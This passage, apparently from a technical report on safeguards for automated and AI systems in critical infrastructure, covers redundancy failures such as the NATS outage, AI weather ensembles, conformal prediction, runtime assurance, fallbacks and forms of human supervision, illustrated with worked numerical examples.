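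4. The flight now seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan, applied the same logic and disconnected itself too.

All this took less than 20 seconds. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without losing both channels.

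The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. According to NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, it was mainly meant to cover hardware failures and broken connections. It offered no protection against a software fault, because any input that stopped one channel would stop the other. For such faults, β in the earlier calculation was 1.

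The repair took almost six hours. The plan stayed at the front of a message queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, the queue resent the plan and the system stopped again. The specialist on call took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, which did not help either. NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, only after more than four hours. Its engineers knew how the queue and the software interacted, and estimate that they found the solution within 30 minutes, which was to move the plan out of the queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

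In the meantime, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. NATS restricted flights from 11:00 until 18:03 and found no safety incidents. But the Civil Aviation Authority estimates that cancellations and delays affected over 700,000 passengers, and the review panel puts the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate waypoints, but the programmers missed this requirement. According to an addendum to the review, NATS found in June 2024 that the original 2018 software had a separate check that would have sent this plan to a person and carried on with the others. Frequentis Comsoft left this check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. A backup still running the 2018 version would therefore have kept working. Keeping a backup one version behind adds diversity with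 little extra work, though it may not have been practical here because the rewrite accommodated a new way of routing flights.

The panel asked NATS to review where it uses diverse software. NATS already has it for radar and radio, but considers the cost of developing and checking it a major obstacle elsewhere. Software written by a second team might also have mishandled the same plan, because the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to make the same mistakes on unusual cases.

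A simpler remedy would have been to set the plan aside instead of passing it to the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed with hindsight that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving it. NATS defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. Limiting the number of plans that could be set aside, say to five, would largely meet that objection. Any later messages about those flights would also have to be held until a person could deal with them, because they might overwrite parts of a plan that the system had never processed.

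### AI and physics in weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a good test of diversity of method. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both. Its AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes, went into operation in July 2025 "side by side" with the physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). The AI system is more accurate for most quantities ECMWF compares.

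Record-breaking weather is the obvious test for a difference between AI and physics-based models, because the local data contain no example of it from which an AI model could learn. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated records more than a physics-based model did. However, the study used AI models that give a single forecast and are trained to minimise the squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 °C and 42 °C are equally likely, such a model predicts 39 °C, and its forecast does not show that a record of 42 °C is possible.

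Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared ensembles instead, using land temperatures from 2022. They counted a record whenever the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Between 39 and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For the two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the figures were 9 to 17% and 11 to 21%. The gap was smaller at weather stations, where the figures were 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble and 50 to 52% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16%, but the ensemble then predicted records too often.

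*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI ensembles did better on record heat and cold in 2022, with mixed results for wind. But its breakdown of the results makes this advantage look less useful for warnings. Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on record heat came from cases where no record occurred, because it gave less weight to a record in those cases.

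Both studies cover a single year, and neither tested ECMWF's own AI model. The ranking can also change depending on which dataset represents the real weather. Wessel and colleagues counted about 796,000 record cases in one ECMWF dataset and 623,000 in another, but only 317,000 appeared in both.

The most useful number for redundancy would be the share of records that both methods miss. The separate miss rates only set limits on it. If the physics-based forecast misses 40% of records and the AI forecast misses 15%, both miss 6% when their misses are independent, and 15% when the physics-based forecast misses every record that the AI forecast misses. In the second case, adding the physics-based forecast would catch no extra records.

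The heatwave of 19 July 2022 shows that physics-based and AI forecasts can at least fail in different ways. In London, the temperature was above every physics-based forecast made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial weight to temperatures near the observed one. In Brussels, the physics-based forecasts were too cool throughout, but the early AI forecasts were too hot. Always trusting one method would have failed in at least one of the two cities.

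The two channels at ECMWF also start from the same analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. An error in the analysis can therefore spoil both forecasts. Even an improvement to it can harm one channel. ECMWF (2026) reports that when both systems were upgraded in May 2026, the new analysis was more accurate but made the AI forecasts significantly worse until ECMWF retrained the AI model on it.

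Shared training data can be another common cause of error. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested three AI models with quite different designs, all trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. All three predicted temperature better than the physics-based ensemble when measured against ERA5, but their error scores two days ahead were 43 to 61% worse than the ensemble's when measured against ECMWF's operational analysis. WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on that analysis, scored 31% better than the ensemble. The models differ in other ways too, but this pattern suggests that shared training data can matter more than different architectures.

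ECMWF is developing AI models that forecast directly from observations, without the shared analysis, partly for resilience. It says that such stand-alone systems are not yet proven in operation. They would remove one common cause of failure, but a failed satellite could still affect every channel that uses its data.

### When two channels disagree

Some systems can simply stop when separately written programs disagree, without determining which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe two examples. On the Airbus A310, the controls for the wing slats and flaps disconnect if the programs' outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, because the crew can land safely without them. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turns the signals red.

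A power grid has no equivalent of a red signal, because the operator has to schedule some amount of generation for tomorrow. It therefore needs a rule for choosing between forecasts, and it needs to know how much disagreement is normal. Suppose both forecasts on the invented grid have a typical error of 600 MW and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The typical difference between them is then 600 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 600 MW. On the day of the stale feed, one forecast drops by 2,000 MW.

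| Raise an alarm if the forecasts differ by more than | False alarms per year | Chance of catching the stale feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 MW | 17 | 91% |
| 1,500 MW | 5 | 80% |
| 1,800 MW | 1 | 63% |

The threshold of 1,200 MW seems reasonable, since 17 extra checks a year are a small burden compared with a shortage. More closely correlated forecasts would allow a tighter threshold, but they would also be more likely to be wrong at the same time without triggering an alarm.

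After an alarm, the first step is to find out why the forecasts differ, starting with the inputs they do not share. A call to the weather service would probably reveal the stale feed within minutes. If there is no time to investigate, using the higher forecast is better than averaging the two. Averaging would leave the forecast 1,000 MW too low and the chance of a shortfall at about 17%, while the higher forecast brings that chance back to 0.6%. As with the doubtful 41 °C reading, erring high is usually less harmful than erring low. Using the higher forecast every day would add about 240 MW to the average schedule, so it makes sense to use it only on days with an alarm.

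Weather forecasters can see when the AI and physics-based forecasts disagree. The flood services that use ECMWF's data draw the AI forecast as a line over the range of the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF also publishes scorecards and known problems for both systems, which can help a forecaster decide which one to believe in a particular situation.

Operators may trust the channel they know best, like the FirstEnergy operator who dismissed a phone call from a neighbouring utility in August 2003. The caller relied on separate equipment, so the call deserved more weight than a screen that showed no problem.

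## Output limits and fallback

When two forecasts disagree or a data check raises a flag, the operator has to decide whether to act on the prediction. In closed-loop use, engineers have to make that decision beforehand by writing a test that can block a prediction and choosing the fallback that takes over. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a set of slides from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, lists four things such a test can monitor: the model's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, and the state of the machine it controls.

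### Conformal prediction

A test on outputs needs some idea of how wrong the model might be. Conformal prediction gets this from the model's past errors. It works with any model and does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve. To get a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time:

1. Take 199 days that played no part in training the model, and let the model forecast each of them.
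2. Sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 95% by the number of errors plus one, which gives 0.95 × 200 = 190. (Round up if the result is not a whole number.)
4. Use the 190th smallest error as the half-width, q.
5. Report tomorrow's forecast as a range, from q below it to q above it.

If tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any rank among 200 errors (itself and the other 199), the chance that it is among the 190 smallest, and so no larger than q, is 190/200 = 95%. On the invented grid, where the typical error is 600 MW, q would be about 1,180 MW.

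The "equally likely" step assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the past and future cases would not change the probability of seeing them. Drift violates this assumption because tomorrow's error comes from a changed process and is more likely to rank near the top. If a change in demand pushes the forecast off by 600 MW on average, the same range contains the true value on only 83% of days. On the day of the stale feed, the chance of containing it is about 9%, even though the range looks as narrow as usual.

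One remedy adjusts the range after every forecast. Let α be the miss rate that the range aims for:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.05 − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095, which widens the range, and a hit raises α by 0.0005. Nineteen hits cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles near 5% even under drift. But the method adjusts to drift only after misses occur, which is too late for the first day of a stale feed.

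Conformal prediction has two weaknesses even without drift. First, the 95% is an average over all days. If one day in ten is very hot and the range works on only 60% of those, it can still reach 95% overall by working on 98.9% of the others. Second, a range that misses only once in a thousand days requires at least 999 past errors. Collecting them takes almost three years of daily forecasts, and the grid may well have changed in that time. Conformal prediction is therefore less dependable on unusual days, which is mainly when a critical system needs protection.

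### Abstention

A system abstains when it withholds a prediction and passes the case to a person or a simpler method. A range of constant width cannot trigger abstention because it is the same every day. Engineers can vary the width by dividing each past error by a measure of that day's difficulty, such as the spread among several forecasts. Suppose the 190th smallest of these ratios is 2. The range then extends twice the day's spread in each direction, which gives ±800 MW for a spread of 400 MW and ±2,000 MW for a spread of 1,000 MW. If the operator has 1,500 MW of reserve, the system could issue the first forecast and abstain on the second. But if all the forecasts use the same frozen temperature feed, the spread stays small and the system does not abstain.

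Abstention helps only if the fallback does better than the model on the cases it receives, which are the hard ones. Suppose the model's typical error rises from 600 to 1,500 MW in storms. A simple method with a typical error of 1,200 MW in all weather should take over on stormy days. If the simple method's error also rises in storms, to 2,500 MW, the operator should keep the model's forecast and use its wide range as a reason to buy more reserve. Comparing the two methods' average errors over all days would not show which is better in storms.

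CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when a model's performance or safety drops too low. They also want emergency procedures to explain how staff can bypass or replace the AI. They leave the choice of thresholds to each operator.

### Hard limits and rate limits

A limit lets the system use a prediction but restricts what it can set in motion. The simplest kind is a hard limit, or clamp:

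applied value = max(lowest allowed, min(highest allowed, requested value))

Suppose the invented grid never schedules for a summer peak below 39,000 MW, however low the forecast is. On the day of the stale feed, this minimum plus the usual reserve comes to 40,500 MW, which cuts the chance of a shortfall from 80% to 20%. But on a cool day with a real peak of 38,000 MW, the minimum adds 1,000 MW of unneeded generation.

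A rate limit restricts how fast a value can change, which suits machinery well. If a valve can move by at most 2% of its range per minute, a bad command takes 50 minutes to open it fully, so staff have time to notice. A rate limit also caps the growing swings that feedback can cause.

Limiting how much a forecast can change from one day to the next can do harm, because the limit treats a real sudden change as an error. Suppose the grid's scheduled peak can change by at most 1,500 MW a day, and yesterday's peak was 38,000 MW. A stale forecast of 38,000 MW would pass. With a working feed, the software would cut the correct forecast of 40,000 MW to 39,500 MW, raising the chance of a shortfall from 0.6% to about 5%.

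Keeping a command within limits does not guarantee that the physical result stays within them. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested software that kept the pilot's commands in a modified F-16 fighter between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is the normal force of gravity. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the command stayed within the limits, but the measured force overshot them by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the software's model assumed. Setting the command limit slightly inside the intended force limit would allow for this.

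### The Simplex architecture

Fixed limits have to be cautious because they don't adjust to what the system is doing at the moment. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* sets out a more flexible arrangement, the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

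*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They can still use the fast program if it can only rearrange the items and a checker confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead.

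A command to a machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's answer is to ask only whether the machine would still be recoverable afterwards. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the definitions. An admissible state satisfies every safety constraint and operational limit. A recoverable state is an admissible one from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The switching rule, in the form given by *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), is:

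- if the complex controller's command would lead to a recoverable state in the next time step, apply it;
- otherwise, apply the simple controller's command.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between admissible and recoverable with a car heading for a wall. At two feet from the wall and 100 miles per hour, the car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because a crash is inevitable. As a numerical example of the rule, suppose a car is 75 m from the wall and moving at 30 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second, and the decision module checks it every half second. At speed v, the car needs v²/(2 × 8) metres to stop.

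| Command for the next half second | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 30 m/s | 60 m | 56 m | Apply |
| Accelerate by 4 m/s² | 32 m/s | 59.5 m | 64 m | Reject and brake |

The decision module does not require an explanation for the complex controller's command to accelerate. This makes the design attractive for machine learning, because engineers do not have to prove anything about the inside of a neural network or repeat the safety proof when they retrain it.

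The safety guarantee still depends on everything outside the complex software. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), it holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, so a fault in the complex software must not be able to block or corrupt them. The model of the machine must also be right. On a wet road where the brakes are half as strong, the car in the table would need 112 m to stop and would already be too close to stop in time. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, wants mathematical proofs of safety for AI in power grids, with continuous monitoring to confirm that real conditions still match the proof's assumptions. His programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was still developing the mathematical languages for this in mid-2025.

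The switching rule can also be too cautious. A simple test that looks one step ahead takes little computing time, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that it becomes conservative when the known safe region is small. The system then switches away from the complex controller in situations that controller could have handled. Engineers can instead simulate the recovery while the system runs, which often reveals a larger safe region. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that a long simulation may be more sensitive to noise.

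Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They clearly can for braking, but it is much less clear that they can for a vision system, where checking the output may be as hard as producing it.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example from service. Its normal flight controller is better but complex, so its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. To benefit from this backup, the aircraft should stay within the conditions the secondary controller can handle, even while the normal controller is flying.

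### Flight experience

The best-documented system of this type in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path over a digital terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It acts only at the last moment to avoid interfering with normal flying, and the pilot can override it.

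Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, supervising from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover but had no way to control the F-16 himself. Auto GCAS pulled the F-16 up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the figures at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated, which may explain the difference. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but neither source reports how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily. The US Navy evidently finds the record convincing, since it is about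 to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to a 2026 Aviation Week report.

Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler method, which mixes the two commands instead of switching between them:

applied command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the remaining safety margin, and β sets how close to the limit the backup begins to take effect. Far from the limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ is one and the backup has full control. In September 2024 the software completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. However, it bobbed up and down near the limits, and the software intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. The tests were few, and Singletary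 has a commercial interest in the results as head of a company that develops such software, but the pilot was deliberately trying to break the limits.

In both cases the software supervised a human pilot. There is less evidence on systems where a neural network is in control. Cofer describes a demonstration where a network steered an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Monitors based on satellite positioning, conventional image processing and motion sensors estimated how far the aircraft was from the centre line, and could slow or stop it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stopped less often on the runway. When the engineers deliberately trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

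*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a similar arrangement for avoiding other aircraft, which the company also tried with an intentionally defective network. A separate mathematical analysis of a collision-avoidance network found that it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Neither set of slides gives a success rate.

New high-performance controllers can fail. In April 2026, a prototype YFQ-42 combat drone crashed because of a fault in its newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

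### Google's data-centre cooling

Cooling in Google's data centres was an early industrial use of machine learning in closed-loop control with several layers of limits. In 2016 Google began using a system from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Operators applied the settings themselves. In August 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

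Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted energy use for many combinations of settings, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met the safety constraints. It discarded any action in which it had low confidence, which is a form of abstention, and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen action again before carrying it out. If something went wrong, or an operator chose to leave AI control, the site returned to its ordinary rule-based controls.

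DeepMind kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings as a result. Even so, it reported that savings on cooling energy rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. This shows that strict limits can still allow large savings, but DeepMind did not report in the announcement how often the safeguards were triggered, so it is unclear how many bad actions they stopped.

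The approach spread beyond Google. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial facilities. Jim Gao, who had led the data-centre work, co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for industrial plants. Errors in cooling control are fairly easy to recover from, because temperatures usually take minutes to become dangerous and the older controls can run the site indefinitely.

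### Stopping safely and continuing to operate

For some systems, the fallback can simply be to stop. In a chemical plant, for example, a model might control the heater of a tank that must not exceed 200 °C. The heater can raise the temperature by at most 3 °C a minute, and after it switches off, heat stored in the walls adds up to 12 °C more. If a separate thermostat checks the tank every minute, it can leave the model in control up to 185 °C and cut the heater's power above that. In the worst case, the tank reaches 188 °C before the next check and then peaks at 200 °C. This fallback needs no forecast, spare capacity or trained staff, and it works in a power cut, but a false alarm spoils a batch.

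Stopping a system is safe only if nobody depends on its output. A shutdown at a waterworks could leave a town without water. NATS's flight-planning software stopped as designed, but air traffic could not stop, and staff working by hand could enter only a small fraction of the usual flight plans.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft in flight can't brake to a standstill as a car can, so its backup has to be a safe pattern of movement, such as circling. Airliners also have fallbacks for their flight controls. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists the levels on Airbus aircraft from the A320 to the A380 as normal law, alternate law, direct law and mechanical backup. Each step down removes some automatic protection or assistance but leaves the crew able to fly the aircraft.

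A power grid must keep running too, and some of its responses have to be automatic. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of balancing loads within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person. They would allow full automation there, with preset constraints and a fallback. Part of the fallback is physical. Dalrymple describes "spinning reserves", which are power plants that run below full output so they can respond at once. They are expensive, and operators who keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready may have to waste renewable energy.

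With a day-ahead forecast, people have some time to act, but it is limited. Suppose the operator of the invented grid rejects the stale forecast and falls back on the simplest method, which assumes that today's demand will equal yesterday's. That gives the same wrong answer, 38,000 MW, because both forecasts reflect yesterday's weather. But the operator knows the simple method is crude, so it doubles the reserve to 3,000 MW when using it. Some of the extra plants need six hours to start, so the operator has to order them by noon for a peak at 18:00. After noon, only 500 MW of extra reserve is available.

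| Decision | Forecast plus reserve | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trusting the stale forecast | 39,500 MW | 80% |
| Fall back after noon | 40,000 MW | 50% |
| Fall back before noon | 41,000 MW | 5% |

The extra reserve makes this fallback safer, since the fallback forecast is no better than the one it replaces. Noon is the latest time to switch, like the braking point in front of the wall, because after it the simple method can no longer bring the system back to safety. Operators therefore need to know the latest time at which each fallback still works, and should set any alarm to sound well before it.

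### A fallback that is rarely used

Critics of this approach can argue that a fallback may not work when it is needed, because idle equipment can break without anyone noticing. If a standby system fails about once in five years and staff discover failures only by testing it, each failure lasts on average half the interval between tests. The system is then unavailable about 10% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.8% of the time with monthly tests.

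People who rely on automation also lose practice at manual control. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that an American aviation safety committee believes declining hand-flying skills contribute to fatal crashes. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect a similar loss of manual skill among plant staff who rely heavily on AI.

Capacity is harder to fix than equipment or skill because automation tends to remove it gradually. A manual procedure may be adequate when a new system starts, but if the system then allows traffic to double while the company cuts staff, the same procedure can fail. Regular tests might miss this if staff run them at quiet times.

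The objection is serious for a grid or an airport but weak for the tank heater, whose fallback is to switch off. Where the service must continue, operators can regularly run on the fallback, including at busy times, to measure how much it can carry. If it cannot carry the full load, they need a quick way to reduce the load, as NATS did by restricting flights. They could also follow the principle Sha sees in the Boeing 777 and never take on more than the backup can handle, though this would give up much of the extra capacity automation was meant to provide.

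## Forms of human supervision and what each demands

Many fallbacks depend on a person who notices that a prediction looks wrong and has the power to act on it. Engineers define that person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system measures something, acts and measures the result. A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. A human over the loop sets the goals and limits beforehand and reviews the results afterwards.

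The practical difference between a person "in the loop" and one "on the loop" is what happens if that person does nothing. Kroposki's mock-up of a grid assistant does not act until a person approves, whereas the automated Nordic balancing market continues unless someone intervenes.

An operator can use several forms of supervision at once. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest supervision on the loop for steady operation and in the loop for restoring service after a failure, when a mistake could cause major harm. They call supervision over the loop "human in command" and recommend it for crises. This form also matters in normal operation, because someone has to set the limits for a system that people don't watch continuously.

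*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides supervision by timescale. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects one AI-written report (real-time oversight), a developer looks for drift across many patients (systemic oversight), and a compliance officer can order retraining after complaints (compliance oversight). The radiologist can correct the report but usually can't repair the model, so the hospital needs a way to pass the problem on to people who can.

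### Approving, vetoing, taking over and shutting down

The position of the supervisor does not settle what that person can do. Four separate powers are involved, and each has its own requirements.

| Power | If the person does nothing | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system does not act | Time to judge every action |
| Veto | The action goes ahead | A delay between the announcement and the action |
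| Take over | The system stays in control | Up-to-date knowledge of the process and practice at running it by hand |
| Shut down | The system keeps running | A safe state or a working fallback |

Requiring human approval protects against wrong actions, but not against failures to act. If the invented grid needs extra plants by noon and the forecaster is away from the desk, a correct recommendation expires before anyone approves it. Approval can also reduce a decision to accepting or rejecting a single answer. GridOptions, a decision-support tool for power grids, instead gives operators evidence for and against several options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based tool of its kind in a transmission operator's control room.

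A supervisor may have formal powers that have no effect in practice. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call these "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that is broken or an intervention that the workplace ignores. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. Management can blur this distinction by requiring operators to write a report each time they overrule the system. Operators may then let a doubtful output stand because they cannot fully justify rejecting it.

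### What a supervisor needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The supervisor must be able to make a relevant difference (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it through (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). Self-control includes staying attentive, which is hard when the job is to watch a fleet of self-driving vehicles that almost never needs help.

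For a control room, it is easier to check five practical requirements. The table applies them to the stale temperature feed.

| Requirement | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the temperature used in the forecast | The screen shows only 38,000 MW |
| Time | The forecaster sees the problem at 10:00 | The forecaster sees it at 15:00, too late to start the slow plants |
| Authority | The forecaster can order more reserve | Only an absent manager can order it |
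| Competence | The forecaster knows that hot days bring about 40,000 MW | A new employee finds 38,000 MW normal |
| Motive | The company rewards reliable supply | The company rewards low spending on reserve |

Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that helps a person meet the four conditions in their definition, rather than as a condition itself. Having enough time helps in a similar way, since a hurried supervisor may fail to understand the problem or to intervene while that is still possible.

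Supervision fails if any one of the five requirements is missing. If each is met on 95% of occasions, independently of the others, all five are met on only 77%. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because it depends on the setting. Their definition therefore applies widely, but each operator has to set its own minimum.

Gaube and colleagues break the information requirement into three parts: the information has to be available, and the supervisor has to notice it and interpret it correctly. All three went wrong before the blackout of August 2003. FirstEnergy's alarms stalled, MISO's operators missed alarms that did arrive, and a FirstEnergy operator dismissed a neighbour's warning. Better screens might have helped with the first two problems, but probably not with the third.

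How much a supervisor needs also depends on the task. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three tasks, which are taking over when a system reaches its limits, detecting errors, and working with the system to achieve better results than either could alone. Taking over is the least demanding if the system alerts the supervisor when help is needed. Detecting an error is harder when, as with the stale forecast, nothing prompts the supervisor to look.

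Their framework includes a template for planning supervision, which they applied to air traffic control among other fields. There, AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and recommend routes that avoid conflicts, though a recommended route may remove one conflict and create another. Controllers can override the tools in their own sector, while their supervisors watch several sectors and can split a busy one. They identified heavy workload and unclear responsibility between controllers and supervisors as possible causes of failure. The exercise shows that the template can reveal weaknesses in a plan, but not that using it prevents accidents.

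*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on Sterz and colleagues' conditions with ideas from research on work design. It argues that supervisors are more likely to have the right intentions if they find their role motivating and meaningful. An employer cannot achieve this by adding AI monitoring to an already full job.

### A time budget

A person can stop a developing fault only if:

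time to notice + diagnose + decide + act < time until the fault becomes irreversible

If a quantity grows at a steady rate r and an alarm sounds when it reaches x, the time left before it reaches the point of no return, L, is (L − x)/r.

Suppose the chemical tank from the previous section had no separate thermostat. The model normally keeps the tank at 170 °C, but a wrong prediction turns the heater to full power, which adds 3 °C a minute. Because stored heat keeps warming the tank after the heater is off, an operator has to switch it off by 188 °C to stay within the 200 °C limit. If the alarm sounds at 176 °C, the operator has (188 − 176)/3 = 4 minutes to do so.

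The table compares this case with a grid disturbance that equipment must counter within a tenth of a second, and with a warning that a bearing will fail in 30 days. All the times are invented.

| | Grid disturbance | Overheating tank | Worn bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 second | 30 seconds | 1 day |
| Diagnose | 5 seconds | 120 seconds | 4 days |
| Decide | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 days |
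| Act | 1 second | 15 seconds | 14 days |
| Total needed | 9 seconds | 195 seconds | 21 days |
| Time available | 0.1 seconds | 240 seconds | 30 days |
| Form of supervision | Over the loop | On the loop | In the loop |

Training cannot cut people's response to the grid disturbance from nine seconds to a tenth of a second, so they can only choose and test the automatic response beforehand and review its record afterwards. How often they review it matters, because a system that acts every 15 minutes can repeat a mistake 672 times between weekly reviews.

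An operator can supervise the tank on the loop. Approving every command would be impractical, because a model that adjusts the heater once a minute would need 1,440 approvals a day. On average, the operator has 45 seconds to spare. If the total response time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the operator will be too late in about 23% of cases. Lowering the alarm threshold to 173 °C adds a minute and cuts this to 4%, but causes more false alarms. A separate thermostat would respond far more consistently, so the operator should not be the only safeguard.

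The bearing example leaves nine days to spare, so a planner can approve the repair in advance. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human-on-the-loop supervision for predictive maintenance, which makes sense for routine monitoring. But when a warning would take a machine out of service and there are weeks to decide, asking for approval has almost no downside. The planner still has a deadline, because parts and repair take 14 days and a decision on day 17 would be too late.

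Some faults speed up as they grow. If a fault doubles every minute, an alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level gives two minutes' warning. Halving the alarm level adds only one minute, so for such faults a more sensitive alarm is a poor substitute for an automatic response.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after an automatic system acted on false sensor readings. The system, MCAS, used no machine learning. It tilted the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. They had to use two separate cutout switches to stop it permanently.

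Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it quickly. KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigator, puts the assumed response time at three seconds. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) reports that federal guidelines assume four seconds. It also reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". CBS News reports that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

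The simulator tests behind the safety assessment also made the fault easier to recognise than it would be in flight. Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS controls, without simulating the failed sensor that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of a failed sensor. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigator, the NTSB, describes these effects, including warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree and a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may be about to stall.

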